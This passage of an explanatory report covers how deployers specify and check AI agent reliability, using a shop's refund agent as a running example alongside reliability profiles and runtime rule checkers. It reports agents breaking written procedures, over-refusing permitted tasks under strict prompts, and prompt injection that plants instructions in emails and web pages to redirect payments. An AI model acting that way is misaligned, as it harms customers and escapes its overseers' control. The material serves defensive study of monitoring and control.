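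The sample is too small because the 267 valid calls are not independent tests. Repeating a call shows whether the model is consistent on that substance but reveals little about other substances. All seven of Gemini's failures, for example, were on one substance. The effective sample size is estimated at between 9 and 267. Counting each substance once gives a failure rate between 0.4% and 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and between 4.8% and 40.7% for voting. These ranges overlap too much to show which is more reliable.

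Milletarì and Kundu measured the same mistake in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as independent tasks gave a standard error of 0.025 for the average success rate. The correct figure was 0.073, almost three times as large. More attempts at the same tasks would not have reduced the standard error much, and could not correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

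Another practical problem is that the study grouped substances by their number of hazard statements. That number is part of the answer, so a deployer could not use it to sort incoming requests. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest using something visible in the request instead, such as the size of the molecule. The refund shop likewise needs groups that software can count, such as requests for items bought more than 30 days ago. "Requests the agent should refuse" may be a natural group for measuring difficulty, but the shop cannot count such requests in its log until someone has decided each case.

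### The objection that an agent has no profile

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that the classical definition of reliability applies to agents. That definition requires a clear idea of what counts as a failure, a distribution of demands, and a limited set of operating conditions. They argue that each is "ill-defined" for an agent built on a language model.

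A failure probability calculated for an agent would depend on false assumptions. It is unclear what counts as a failure, because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route or produce a result that looks acceptable but breaks an unwritten rule. There is no fixed distribution of demands to average over, because the agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that no one listed at design time. Its operating conditions also change with the surrounding software, data and users.

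They propose measuring behavior directly. One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency, which they calculate by running each task several times, finding its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. If an agent approves the same valid refund on three of five attempts, p is 0.6 and the score for that task is 0.04. The score is 1 if the agent approves the refund every time or wrongly denies it every time, because the measure separates consistency from success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy had risen much more.

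These measures are useful, but they still depend on an operational profile. One of the two benchmarks in the study consists of 26 airline customer service tasks, and the consistency score weights them equally, which amounts to a profile in which each task makes up 1/26 of demand. An airline where half of all customers want to change a booking would need different weights. Any average over tasks requires a choice of weights, and writing them down at least lets a deployer check whether they match its own demand.

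Rabanser and colleagues expect that safety standards for agents will eventually require defined failures and operating conditions, but they argue that researchers should begin measuring before those definitions are settled. Their disagreement with the people who build operational profiles is therefore partly about timing.

Zhao holds that a reliability figure always describes particular users, and recommends narrowing the claim to one kind of task for one population. Each user group gets its own profile, with ranges for any shares that aren't known exactly. The claim includes the version of the service it covers and the changes that would require a new assessment.

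His example is a support service that answers billing questions. The hypothetical company will accept it only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. Tests give an estimate of 1.8% with an upper confidence bound of 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance, although the true rate may still be below 2.5%.

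Zhao's service can recommend actions but cannot change an account. He acknowledges that an agent that acts is harder to assess, because its profile has to include the state of its tools and surroundings, and because a failure can occur partway through a task that ends well. He leaves a full method for agents to future research. HIP-LLM is similarly limited because it assumes that one task does not affect the next, and it warns against applying its method to agents whose tasks are linked through memory or tools.

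### Applying the replies to the refund agent

The shop could claim that the agent mishandles fewer than 2.5% of refund requests from retail customers in an ordinary month, under the current returns policy and with the order database online. One demand is everything a customer writes about one refund, from the first message until the agent pays, refuses or passes the case to a person. Counting repeated messages about the same refund as a single demand removes one source of dependence between tests.

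Suppose the agent mishandles three of the 300 refund requests in the shop's trial. The estimated failure rate is 1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.6%, so the trial narrowly fails to support the claim. With two failures, the bound would be about 2.1%, and the trial would support the claim. Both calculations assume 300 separate cases. If staff wrote 30 cases and reworded each one ten times, the shop would have much less evidence than 300 separate cases would provide, for the same reason as in the chemical study.

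Separate profiles for user groups would also help. Suppose 5% of refund requests come from businesses that order in bulk, and the agent mishandles 10% of these but only 1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 1.45%, well below the limit, but the agent would mishandle 300 of the 3,000 business requests each month. A claim about all customers would be true, but business customers couldn't use it to judge how often the agent would mishandle their own requests.

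The objection's point about demands is the weakest of its three parts here. The shop has an inbox full of past requests, most of which fall into a few types. Some customers will ask for things nobody expected, but the shop can put these requests in an "other" group, count them, and test a sample. The agent may still change the mix of requests. If word spreads that it pays without asking many questions, more people will ask it to pay, and the shop can't see that change in logs from before launch.

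Defining failure takes more work. The shop must decide whether a correct refund counts as a failure if the agent paid it without looking up the order. It can settle such cases in writing and set separate limits for late replies and payments to the wrong person. Detecting failures is harder than defining them. A reviewer would probably mark the $60 refund to the account thief as correct, so the measured failure rate would be too low however many conversations the shop reviewed.

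A claim about narrower operating conditions is easier to support but covers fewer situations. The shop's claim does not apply while the order database is down, so the shop needs either to test the agent separately during an outage or to have a rule that stops refunds until the database returns. The shop also needs to notice when something has changed so that it can reassess the claim. It knows when it edits its returns policy, but the model's developer might update the model without changing its name. The chemical study, for example, used the general names GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which do not specify a dated version.

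The replies therefore work fairly well for an agent with one job, a stable group of customers and a log, but much less well for a general-purpose assistant. Its deployer could still make a claim about one recurring task, such as filing expense reports at a particular company. For the assistant as a whole, there may be too little evidence to support any failure rate. Zhao accepts this and would have the assessor report that the claim is unsupported rather than give a number.

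## What a written envelope contains

Makers of automated cars and connected household devices already write down how their products should behave. In 2026, a group at MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, proposed a similar document for AI agents at financial firms. All three kinds of document set limits, but none includes the expected frequencies that a behavioral envelope needs.

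### Operating conditions for automated cars

An automated car's operational design domain covers conditions such as geography, time of day and road characteristics, all examples from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. A manufacturer might restrict a system to divided highways in dry weather, at no more than 60 kilometers an hour. ISO 34503, an international standard for describing these domains, sorts the conditions into scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic).

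J3016 also assigns levels based on how much of the driving the system does and who takes over when it can't continue. At level 3, a person must take over when the system prompts them to, while at level 4 the system brings the car to a safe stop by itself. The level and the domain should be stated together, because a system that needs no help on a dry highway may need it in snow.

An operational design domain doesn't need a long list of permitted actions, because a car can do little besides steer, brake and accelerate. In the MLCommons proposal *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) borrow the concept but argue that specifying operating conditions isn't enough for agents, which can do far more than a car.

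### Expected traffic for connected devices

*Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) describes an internet standard that lets a device's maker declare which connections the device needs. Its introductory example is a light bulb controlled over the internet, which may need to contact one online service but has no reason to contact a printer.

The device gives the local network a web address. The network's management software downloads the maker's list of allowed connections from that address and translates it into settings for the nearest switch, which then blocks everything else. By default, the device can also reach local services that look up internet names and set clocks. A printer's list might let any computer send print jobs but only local computers open the settings page.

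The maker can't know the layout of every customer's network, so the file can contain blanks. For example, the maker can permit connections to "my-controller", and the local administrator then specifies which machine that is. The administrator also makes the final decision, since the maker's entries are "not directives, but suggestions". An agent's vendor and its deployer could divide the work in the same way. The vendor could write that large refunds need a manager's approval, and a shop deploying the agent could specify the amount and the manager.

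A switch can check every line of the access rules because they concern only addresses, connection types and directions. For the same reason, it can't detect misuse that follows the rules. If someone hijacks the light bulb and sends stolen data through its one permitted service, the traffic still matches the description, much as a $60 refund to an account thief matches the shop's rules.

The method also depends on the device having few uses. Lear and colleagues exclude laptops and phones because their makers cannot foresee a specific pattern of communication. They also exclude single-purpose devices that communicate very broadly. Deployers of general-purpose agents have the same difficulty as makers of laptops and phones.

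| | Operational design domain | Manufacturer Usage Description | Agent Reliability Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A driving system | A type of device | One agent, as one organization has configured it |
| Usual author | The system's maker | The device's maker or an integrator | The deployer |
| Conditions | Roads, weather, traffic, speed | Very few | Use case, data, customers, jurisdiction, cost of failure |
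| Autonomy | Separate SAE levels | None | Five tiers |
| Permitted actions | No general list | Network connections | Classes of action |
| Prohibited actions | No general list | All other connections | An explicit list |
| Response at the limit | A person takes over or the car stops safely | The network blocks the connection | The agent halts, refuses or asks a person |
| Expected frequencies | None | None | None |

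### The deployment as the unit

For a summit in 2025, MLCommons asked its community to list the evaluations they would need to decide whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund (MLCommons, 2025). That December, an MLCommons working group published a prototype set of benchmarks for agent products (MLCommons, 2025). One of its principles is that a product "stays confined to its set boundaries".

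The Agent Reliability Profile describes a deployment because a product benchmark can't cover the boundaries that a particular customer sets. The deployment includes the model and its version, the surrounding software, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment and the accountable owner. If two shops buy the same refund agent, and one lets it pay up to $200 while the other lets it pay up to $2,000, each needs its own Profile, although the vendor's test results can support both.

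The Profile is a working draft from September 2026, circulated for comment. Its lead author, Michael Hsu, is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator. According to MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), he co-chairs the working group behind the project, which includes several banks.

Hsu and colleagues write the scope of a deployment D as:

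S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, O is the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and C is the set of controls, which the draft calls the control envelope. The deployer claims that the agent works reliably within this scope and makes no claim about anything outside it.

The autonomy tiers run from T0 to T4. An agent at T0 can only read or suggest. At T1, it helps with single actions that a person starts. At T2, it carries out several steps, but a person approves every material action. At T3, it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4, it acts without real-time approval, and if it can't continue, the system must put itself into a tested safe state. The refund agent would be at T3, since it pays small refunds on its own and refers the rest to a person.

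The operational design domain covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. The draft lists 52 possible use cases in finance, from handling complaints to rebalancing portfolios, and states that the list is expected to grow.

The twelve classes of action are ordered roughly by how hard they are to reverse. Reading records is first. Emailing a customer is seventh and counts as hard to reverse, while moving funds is ninth and counts as irreversible. Changing access permissions and creating other agents come last because they can increase what the agent can do. Even the shop's modest agent has one of the more serious classes, moving funds. A $60 refund and a $60,000 one both fall in that class, so the $200 limit belongs with the controls.

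The draft's 55 controls, grouped in six layers, include spending caps, limited credentials, approval steps, logs and a kill switch. The deployer chooses among them, and the Profile records the choice but does not require a minimum set.

Hsu and colleagues give an example Profile for an agent that investigates alerts about possible money laundering at a retail bank. The agent may read case data, draft an account of the evidence and recommend a decision, but it is not allowed to close a case, freeze an account, contact the customer or file a report with the authorities. The claim covers two patterns of suspicious activity, including rapid movement of funds, and excludes terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and several others. A reader would therefore know not to rely on the agent for a sanctions case, even if it performs well on other cases.

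The Profile has no place to forecast how often each type of request will arrive. It can include maximum amounts and speeds, and the results of repeated tests. But the draft calls for a balanced set of scenarios, with difficult and hostile cases alongside routine ones, so the test results would not show how the agent performs in an ordinary month.

### Tests that could show a Profile to be false

Each part of the scope can fail a test. Testers can compare the list of permitted actions with the agent's actual access. If the shop has declared that the agent can't change addresses, but the agent's database credential allows it, the claim is false even if the agent has never used that access. Testers also check that every control in the document is running, so an approval step that exists only in a policy manual fails.

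To test the operational design domain, testers give the agent a request from outside it and see whether the agent notices. In the draft's example, someone tells a market research agent to handle a margin call, which is a demand for extra collateral. The agent should refuse. If it proceeds, the claim about its domain is false, even if it handles the margin call correctly.

Autonomy is harder to test because it depends on how people review the agent's actions. A deployer may claim T2 because a manager approves every material action. Suppose the manager approves 500 refunds in a row, each within three seconds. Under the draft, the agent is at T3 whatever its settings are, because nobody is reviewing its decisions. Evidence for T2 would include how long people take to approve actions and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

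Testers can also insert harmless errors. The shop could block a payment in advance, show its manager a proposed refund of $450 on a $45 order, and see whether the manager catches it. The proportion caught over many such tests directly measures how well the manager's review works. Hsu and colleagues cite automation research in which people supervising a competent system become slower and less attentive. They conclude that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be less dangerous than a T3 agent that relies on an inattentive person.

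The draft does not set a threshold at which approval becomes reflexive. It also does not establish which patterns in the logs show careful review, or whether results from planted errors predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. A quick approval may be correct, since a manager needs little time to recognize a valid refund. Until someone tests thresholds, two assessors could choose different tiers for the same log.

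The draft uses pass-or-fail conditions, called floors, for failures that good results elsewhere can't offset. For the money laundering agent, inventing a fact in a draft report would break a floor and block the Profile, even if the agent's average performance was excellent.

### From asserted to independently verified

The draft has three levels of assurance:

| Level | Who does the work | What it involves | What the deployer may claim |
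|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | The deployer | Software compiles documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result | "This is what we believe we have deployed" |
| 2, Validated | The deployer | The deployer tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions |
| 3, Verified | An independent assessor | The assessor runs the same kind of tests and signs a report | The level 2 claim, with independent evidence |

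Level 1 is documentation. Nobody runs the agent at this level, so behavioral evidence begins at level 2. The compiling software can still find contradictions, such as a policy that specifies read-only access when the credential allows writing.

The four parts of the scope can have different levels, and the lowest is the agent's overall level. For example, if the list of actions has been independently verified but the deployer has only asserted the controls, the agent is at level 1. Without this rule, a deployer could pay for independent tests of the easiest part and advertise the result as if it covered the whole agent.

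Even level 3 results don't allow a fair comparison between firms, because each test takes place in one firm's environment. The draft therefore proposes a separate benchmark in which an assessor runs agents on hidden scenarios in a shared environment. This comparison would be fairer, but the shared environment would differ from every firm's own.

No pilot results appear to be public. The draft's two full examples, the money laundering agent and a coding agent, are hypothetical. The draft proposes five phases, and the first would check whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. In the second, institutions would write level 1 Profiles for real agents and record the effort. In the third, they would run tests, and the phase would count as a success if the findings surprised them, for example by exposing permissions broader than policy allows. The fourth phase would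 address who qualifies as an independent assessor, so level 3 is only a design for now.

### A ceiling for platforms with thousands of agents

Writing a document for each agent is hard when staff can create agents themselves. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform, Eliza. Teams at the payments company Stripe continuously create and modify agents, and the company's platform connects an agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools.

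Separate Profiles for each agent would leave out what the agents share. If the platform gives every agent a credential with too much access, they all have the same fault, and that fault might not appear in any of their Profiles. A single ordinary Profile for the platform would be too broad, since it would have to permit everything that any agent there might do.

The proposed Platform Baseline Profile sets upper limits for every agent on the platform. No agent may exceed a stated autonomy tier without passing a defined approval step. Actions outside a stated list are technically unavailable, so this limit doesn't depend on agents following instructions. No session may reach data outside its authorized context. The platform also keeps an unalterable record of the tools and permissions each session actually had.

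Each agent's Profile then refers to the platform's and inherits its controls. If the shop's platform prevents all agents from changing addresses, the refund agent inherits that limit, and its own Profile adds the $200 cap. An independent assessor could verify the platform once, while most agents on it kept inexpensive level 1 Profiles that software generated from their settings. The ceiling concerns only containment, so an agent can stay below it and still do poor work.

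If any agent on the platform changes even one address, the platform's claimed ceiling is disproved, and every Profile that relies on it is void. Random testing can't provide much assurance for a claim this strict, since even 10,000 sessions without a breach would not rule out a rate of nearly 300 breaches in a million. The draft therefore relies more on the design of the platform's controls and uses hostile tests to look for a counterexample.

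This arrangement saves work but concentrates risk, because a defect in the platform would undermine thousands of Profiles at once. The draft acknowledges that nobody has settled how to run hostile tests across so many agents. The method also requires a complete list of available tools. Firms with a mix of old systems may be unable to produce one, and the draft recommends close scrutiny of any agent that lacks it.

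### What industry guidance asks for now

Deployers can already get templates from cloud providers. In its Agentic AI Lens, a collection of engineering advice, AWS asks for a job description for every agent. The description covers the agent's purpose, the people who depend on it, its level of autonomy, measurable targets, topics outside its scope, and procedures for passing work to a person. Technical and business staff should both approve it. AWS warns against choosing targets because they are easy to measure. A customer service agent with a target for response time but none for resolving problems may give quick, useless answers.

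Another page in the collection, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP01 Design agents for specific and atomic tasks*, recommends giving each agent one narrow function. The deployer specifies what a valid input looks like, and software rejects anything else before it reaches the language model. The agent's output must also follow a fixed format. The page recommends testing on representative inputs before deployment, but it doesn't explain how to tell which inputs are representative. Both pages give advice without reporting a trial of it.

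Bank examiners have begun to ask similar questions. In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examining banks' use of super intelligence, the agency's new term for AI. The framework's first topic is purpose, which the OCC defines as the actions a system or agent may execute. The OCC notes that a simple agent able to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. However, the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

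Developers of AI models publish model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, performance and limitations, and the conditions under which the developer evaluated it. System cards do the same for systems with several components. Hsu and colleagues treat both as useful evidence from an earlier stage, since the developer chooses the tasks and test conditions.

### A test of one written requirement

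Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes tests of a demonstration agent for bank customer support. Under the written requirement, the agent had to verify authorization before reading or changing the data of any customer with a sensitive risk label. Microsoft's tool ASSERT generated conversations from this requirement, ran them against the agent and recorded the agent's tool calls.

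The agent had a working authorization check, but only for deposit accounts. Developers had later added loans, brokerage accounts and client records without connecting them to the check. On 72 test prompts, the agent violated the requirement 8% of the time. A more defensive prompt lowered this to 6%, and a software rule covering all the services lowered it to 0%. Neither change caused the agent to block legitimate requests in this test.

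The sentence in the document therefore covered more than the software enforced, and a reviewer who read only the document would not have noticed. The new rule may also have a gap. In the excerpt that Microsoft published, a record with no risk label counts as standard, so a new service without a label could escape the check. Under the Manufacturer Usage Description, by contrast, the network blocks whatever a device's file doesn't permit.

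Microsoft's second requirement was harder to turn into a rule because no field in the data distinguished honest users from those who pressured the agent by claiming authority they had not proved. On 120 new cases, a stricter prompt and a separate AI classifier each eliminated the violations. The agent mishandled 47% of the behavior it should have permitted with the stricter prompt, and 27% with the classifier. Microsoft describes the classifier as an improvement on this measure, but the original agent also mishandled 27%.

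All the cases were synthetic, and Microsoft cautions that the percentages don't measure how common the failures are in real use. Unlike a job description, though, the tests provide evidence that a particular agent broke a particular written requirement.

### An envelope for the refund agent

The shop can combine these approaches on one page. It sets conditions, as in automated driving; bans everything unlisted, as with connected devices; and describes a single deployment, as in the Profile. It then adds the frequencies it expects. The numbers below are invented, and a real shop would take them from its own records.

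| Part | Entry | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Refund agent 1.0, on one dated model version, with tools to look up orders, issue refunds and send email | Software |
| Owner | The head of customer service answers for the agent and this document | Judgment |
| Purpose | Answer questions about orders, decide refund requests, and direct address changes to the account page | Judgment |
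| Conditions | Retail customers, the current returns policy, and the order database online | Software |
| Conditions | An ordinary month, with no product recall or holiday rush | Judgment |
| Permitted | Look up only the orders of the customer who wrote | Software |
| Permitted | Email only the address on that customer's account | Software |
| Permitted | Refund an order only after looking it up in the same conversation | Software |
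| Permitted | Without approval, refund at most $200 in total per order, and never more than the customer paid | Software |
| Permitted | Refund items that arrived faulty, or that the customer returned unused within 30 days | Software for the date, judgment for the rest |
| Prohibited | Any other use of a tool, including changing an address | Software |
| Prohibited | Promise anything that the returns policy does not offer | Judgment |
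| Pass to a person | Refunds above $200 and orders from businesses | Software |
| Pass to a person | Reports of a stolen account, and requests the agent cannot interpret | Judgment |
| Expected requests | 200,000 a month: about 60% order status, 30% refunds and 10% address changes | Judgment to sort them, software to count |
| Expected tool calls | About 750,000 lookups, 200,000 emails and 48,000 refunds a month | Software |
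| Expected decisions | Of 60,000 refund requests, the agent pays 48,000, refuses 7,000 and passes 5,000 to a person | Software |
| Alarm | More than 200 refunds, or more than $15,000 in refunds, in any hour | Software |
| Success | The agent mishandles fewer than 2.5% of refund requests | Judgment, on a random sample |

Some of the wording closes gaps in the shop's original rules. "Refund no more than $200 without approval" would have allowed two refunds of $150 on the same order, so the limit now applies to the combined refunds on an order. The ban on refunding more than the customer paid addresses a common error. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most frequent type of violation in tests of agents at Princeton.

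The hourly alarm is based on the expected frequencies. The shop expects 48,000 refunds a month, or about 67 an hour. If the average refund is $50, that is about $3,300 an hour. The alarm leaves room for busy periods but would still catch 400 refunds of $199 in one hour. The monthly figures also need acceptable ranges, since the shop will almost never issue exactly 48,000 refunds.

Software alone can check 11 of the 19 entries, mostly those about amounts, recipients and the order of steps. Whether the customer deserves a refund depends largely on whether the item arrived faulty, and the agent usually has only the customer's word for that. A reviewer reading the same conversation may not be able to tell either, unless the shop asks for a photograph or inspects the returned item.

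The shop can make some entries easier to check by rewriting them. Checking the entry "Promise anything that the returns policy does not offer" takes judgment when the agent writes its own emails. If the agent had to choose from a set of approved replies, software could enforce the limit, but customers with unusual questions would get worse answers. For reports of a stolen account, software could search for phrases such as "I didn't order this", which would find some of the real customers who write in, but not the thieves.

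## Turning the envelope into checks on tool calls

Software can check 11 of the 19 entries in the refund agent's envelope, but only after someone rewrites each one as a condition on tool calls. One entry permits a refund only after the agent has looked up the order in the same conversation. Another limits refunds without approval to $200. A programmer could turn these two into an enforced rule in four steps.

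The programmer first names the actions. The agent has three tools, `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`, and each call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as an order number and an amount. In naming the actions, the programmer has to settle questions that the sentences left open, such as whether the agent has "looked up" an order if the lookup returns an error.

The second step is to state the conditions on the arguments of a single call (an amount of at most $200) and on the sequence of calls (a lookup before a refund). In the third step, a compiler translates these conditions into a checker. Before the tool runs, the checker compares each proposed call with the conditions and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Kaul and colleagues add a signed receipt for every decision, which records the exact versions of the rules used so that an auditor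 can repeat the check later.

### One refund rule, written three ways

| Form | Rule | Example it blocks | Example it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Allow only `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email` | Changing an address | A $5,000 refund |
| Argument limit | Allow `issue_refund` only if the amount is at most $200 | A $201 refund | A $199 refund on a $45 order |
| Dependence on an earlier lookup | Also require an earlier `look_up_order` for the same order, and an amount no higher than the price it returned | A $199 refund on a $45 order | A $60 refund to an account thief |

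A checker needs only the tool's name to apply the tool list. It needs the whole proposed call to apply the argument limit, and the third version also requires a record of the conversation so far. The more detailed versions stop more bad refunds, but each new condition can also stop a good one. If the lookup returns prices without tax, the third version will block every full refund on a taxed order.

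The envelope also limits the combined refunds on one order to $200, which a checker can't enforce using only the record of the current conversation. A customer could get $150 today and another $150 tomorrow in a new conversation, and a checker that starts from zero in each conversation would allow both. The shop could fix this by having the lookup return any earlier refunds on the order. The alarm for more than 200 refunds in an hour also needs a counter that all conversations share.

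### Contracts and rules over sequences

Programmers have long attached conditions like these to ordinary software. In design by contract, a method Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s, a precondition must hold before a piece of code runs, a postcondition after it finishes, and an invariant throughout. For the refund tool, a precondition could be that the amount is positive, a postcondition that the tool returns a confirmation number, and an invariant that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid.

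An agent's contract needs more flexibility because there may be several good ways to handle a request. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore defines the acceptable outcome as a class that can include valid resolutions, justified abstentions and handovers to a person. It puts limits that change often, or that several contracts share, in a separate "operating envelope" with its own version number. The shop could then lower its $200 limit before Christmas without editing anything else.

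*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which checks contracts over a whole sequence of tool calls. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's own behavior. For the shop, the assumption might be that the order database gives valid answers, and the guarantee might be that the agent refunds only within the limit. Because the two are separate, a report can show whether the database or the agent broke the contract.

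ContrAgent's rules use linear temporal logic over finite traces, a notation for the order of events in a sequence that ends. The rule that a lookup must come before any refund is:

(¬refund U lookup) ∨ G ¬refund

Here ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and G means "always". The formula means that the agent either issues no refund until it has done a lookup, or issues no refund at all. Without the second half, a conversation with neither a lookup nor a refund, such as one where the customer only wants to change an address, would break the rule.

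Each formula corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one event at a time. The machine for this rule starts in a state meaning "no lookup yet". A lookup moves it to a second state, where refunds are allowed. A refund in the first state would move it to a permanent failure state, so the checker blocks that call before the tool runs. Running totals are kept in separate counters, which keeps the machine small, and the computation needed for a check does not grow with the length of the conversation.

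This formula is still weaker than the third version in the table, because it would allow a refund on one order after the agent looked up a different one. To prevent that, the formula would also have to require that the order numbers match.

In one of the paper's examples, a contract requires approval before any refund and limits it to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, the checker blocks the call. It can also substitute a safe alternative or refer the case to a person. The agent receives a short message with the rule it broke and, where possible, a next step, such as checking the policy first.

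A rule that requires a later action, such as "Email the customer after every refund", cannot fail halfway through a conversation, because the agent may still send the email. ContrAgent keeps the obligation open, reminds the agent at the end and records a failure if it never does.

A person can write the rules, or a language model can derive them from the policy document. If a model writes them, it fills in a formula using a fixed vocabulary of conditions, and ContrAgent translates the result back into English for a person to review. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then looks for conflicts between rules. For example, it would detect a conflict between a rule that allows at most five calls to a tool and one that requires more than seven.

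### What ContrAgent caught and missed

Xiao and colleagues ran their main live test on SOPBench, a set of customer service tasks with written procedures. They used 40 tasks in each of seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library. The procedure permits what the customer wants in some tasks and forbids it in others, so an agent that refuses everything scores badly. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model.

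| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

All three safeguards blocked most forbidden tasks, but only ContrAgent did so without also stopping many permitted ones. The gap widened as procedures grew longer. When the procedure had ten or more conditions, the agent that had it in its prompt completed only 18% of permitted tasks.

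Keeping the check outside the agent helped when the model was weaker. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent could not make the weaker model more capable, though, and completed tasks fell from 90% to 68%.

When the researchers replayed recorded runs from 23 models through the same rules, ContrAgent caught about 75% of the runs that violated a procedure, so the 98% is not a catch rate for violations in general. ContrAgent wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models, and 4.5% for the worst model. The researchers attribute the missed violations to conditions that their rules did not cover, rather than to errors in reading the tool calls. A deployer's checker can therefore apply every rule correctly and still miss violations because nobody wrote the relevant rule.

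They also replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in emails, web pages and other material that the agent reads. ContrAgent blocked actions whose target, such as a payee or an email address, came from that material and was not among the task's legitimate targets. Across 22 models, the attack success rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. This somewhat overstates the protection a deployer would get, because the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own answers, which a deployer would not have. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no harmful tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent or changed its reply.

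The same rules can grade finished runs. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 runs on τ²-bench, another set of customer service tasks, against 37 rules. Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, got the right final result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it broke at least one rule every time it did so. Almost all of its successful runs broke a ban on sending the customer text and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, it got the right result and followed the remaining rules in all four attempts on 19% to 59% of tasks. A violation count is therefore of little use until someone separates breaches of form from breaches that could hurt a customer. In 46% of its successful telecom runs, o4-mini changed an account before looking up the customer's data usage, which is a more serious concern.

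### Following a value from one call to the next

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces the written specifications that come with "skills", which are bundles of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load. In the paper's main example, one skill estimates how a car's camera is moving, and another uses the estimate to pick out pedestrians and other moving objects. A rule requires the estimate to be validated before the second skill uses it. In a recorded run, no single call looked wrong, but the agent validated only the final output, which passed because its format was correct.

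VIGIL detects this by following the estimate from call to call. Before each call runs, a solver tests whether it would contradict the rules given everything that has happened so far, and if so identifies the call at fault. On 152 labeled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alerts were correct. On another 216 runs of published skills, it found 34 confirmed violations, including one that exposed a defect in NVIDIA's specifications. But VIGIL checks only tool calls, so if a skill runs a script that deletes files internally, it misses the deletion.

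He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, also follow values between calls. One of their rules requires an airline agent to take a refund amount from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. The shop's version would be:

For every refund c, there is an earlier lookup c′ with order(c′) = order(c) and result(c′) ⇝ amount(c)

The arrow ⇝ means that the amount depends on the result of the lookup. The rule stops the agent from inventing a figure, but not from doing bad arithmetic. An agent that doubled the price would satisfy the rule, so the shop still needs its upper limit.

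Soteria's main addition is to check a plan before the agent acts. The agent writes its plan as a small program with steps and branches, and a verifier tests every path. In one example, a plan to cancel a flight checks that the customer booked within 24 hours but not whether the customer has already flown, so the verifier rejects it and the agent tries again. A second checker examines each tool call during the run, because the agent may stray from the plan or the verifier may fail to finish.

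Verifying a plan helps enforce rules that require a later action. For example, one rule in the tests requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A checker that only blocks calls cannot make the agent do this, but a verifier can reject a plan that leaves out the read.

He and colleagues ran Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and recorded no rule violations. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best alternative. The absence of violations is less surprising because Soteria enforced the same rules that defined a violation. The researchers also corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. When they removed the runtime checker and kept the verified plans, 20% of runs on one model and 42% on another broke a rule. Preventing all violations therefore depends on the runtime checker,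 while the plans mainly help the agent finish its work.

Preparing the rules took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks, and each set had between 24 and 41 formulas. Running costs were higher. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 12.5 cents instead of 3.1, because the agent planned again after each message from the customer.

Strict rules can also reduce how much work an agent completes. On a set of long office tasks, Opus 4.6 with no safeguards reached the right result in 30% of runs, but only 12% of runs did so without breaking a rule. With Soteria, 19% of runs reached the right result, all without breaking a rule. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the violations would have done.

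### Agent Behavioral Contracts and drift

Some expectations are too loose to justify blocking every breach. The shop may want its agent to stay polite, but one curt sentence is not a reason to stop a refund. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard rules, which the agent must never break, from soft rules, which it may break briefly if it recovers. A contract also includes preconditions and corrective steps.

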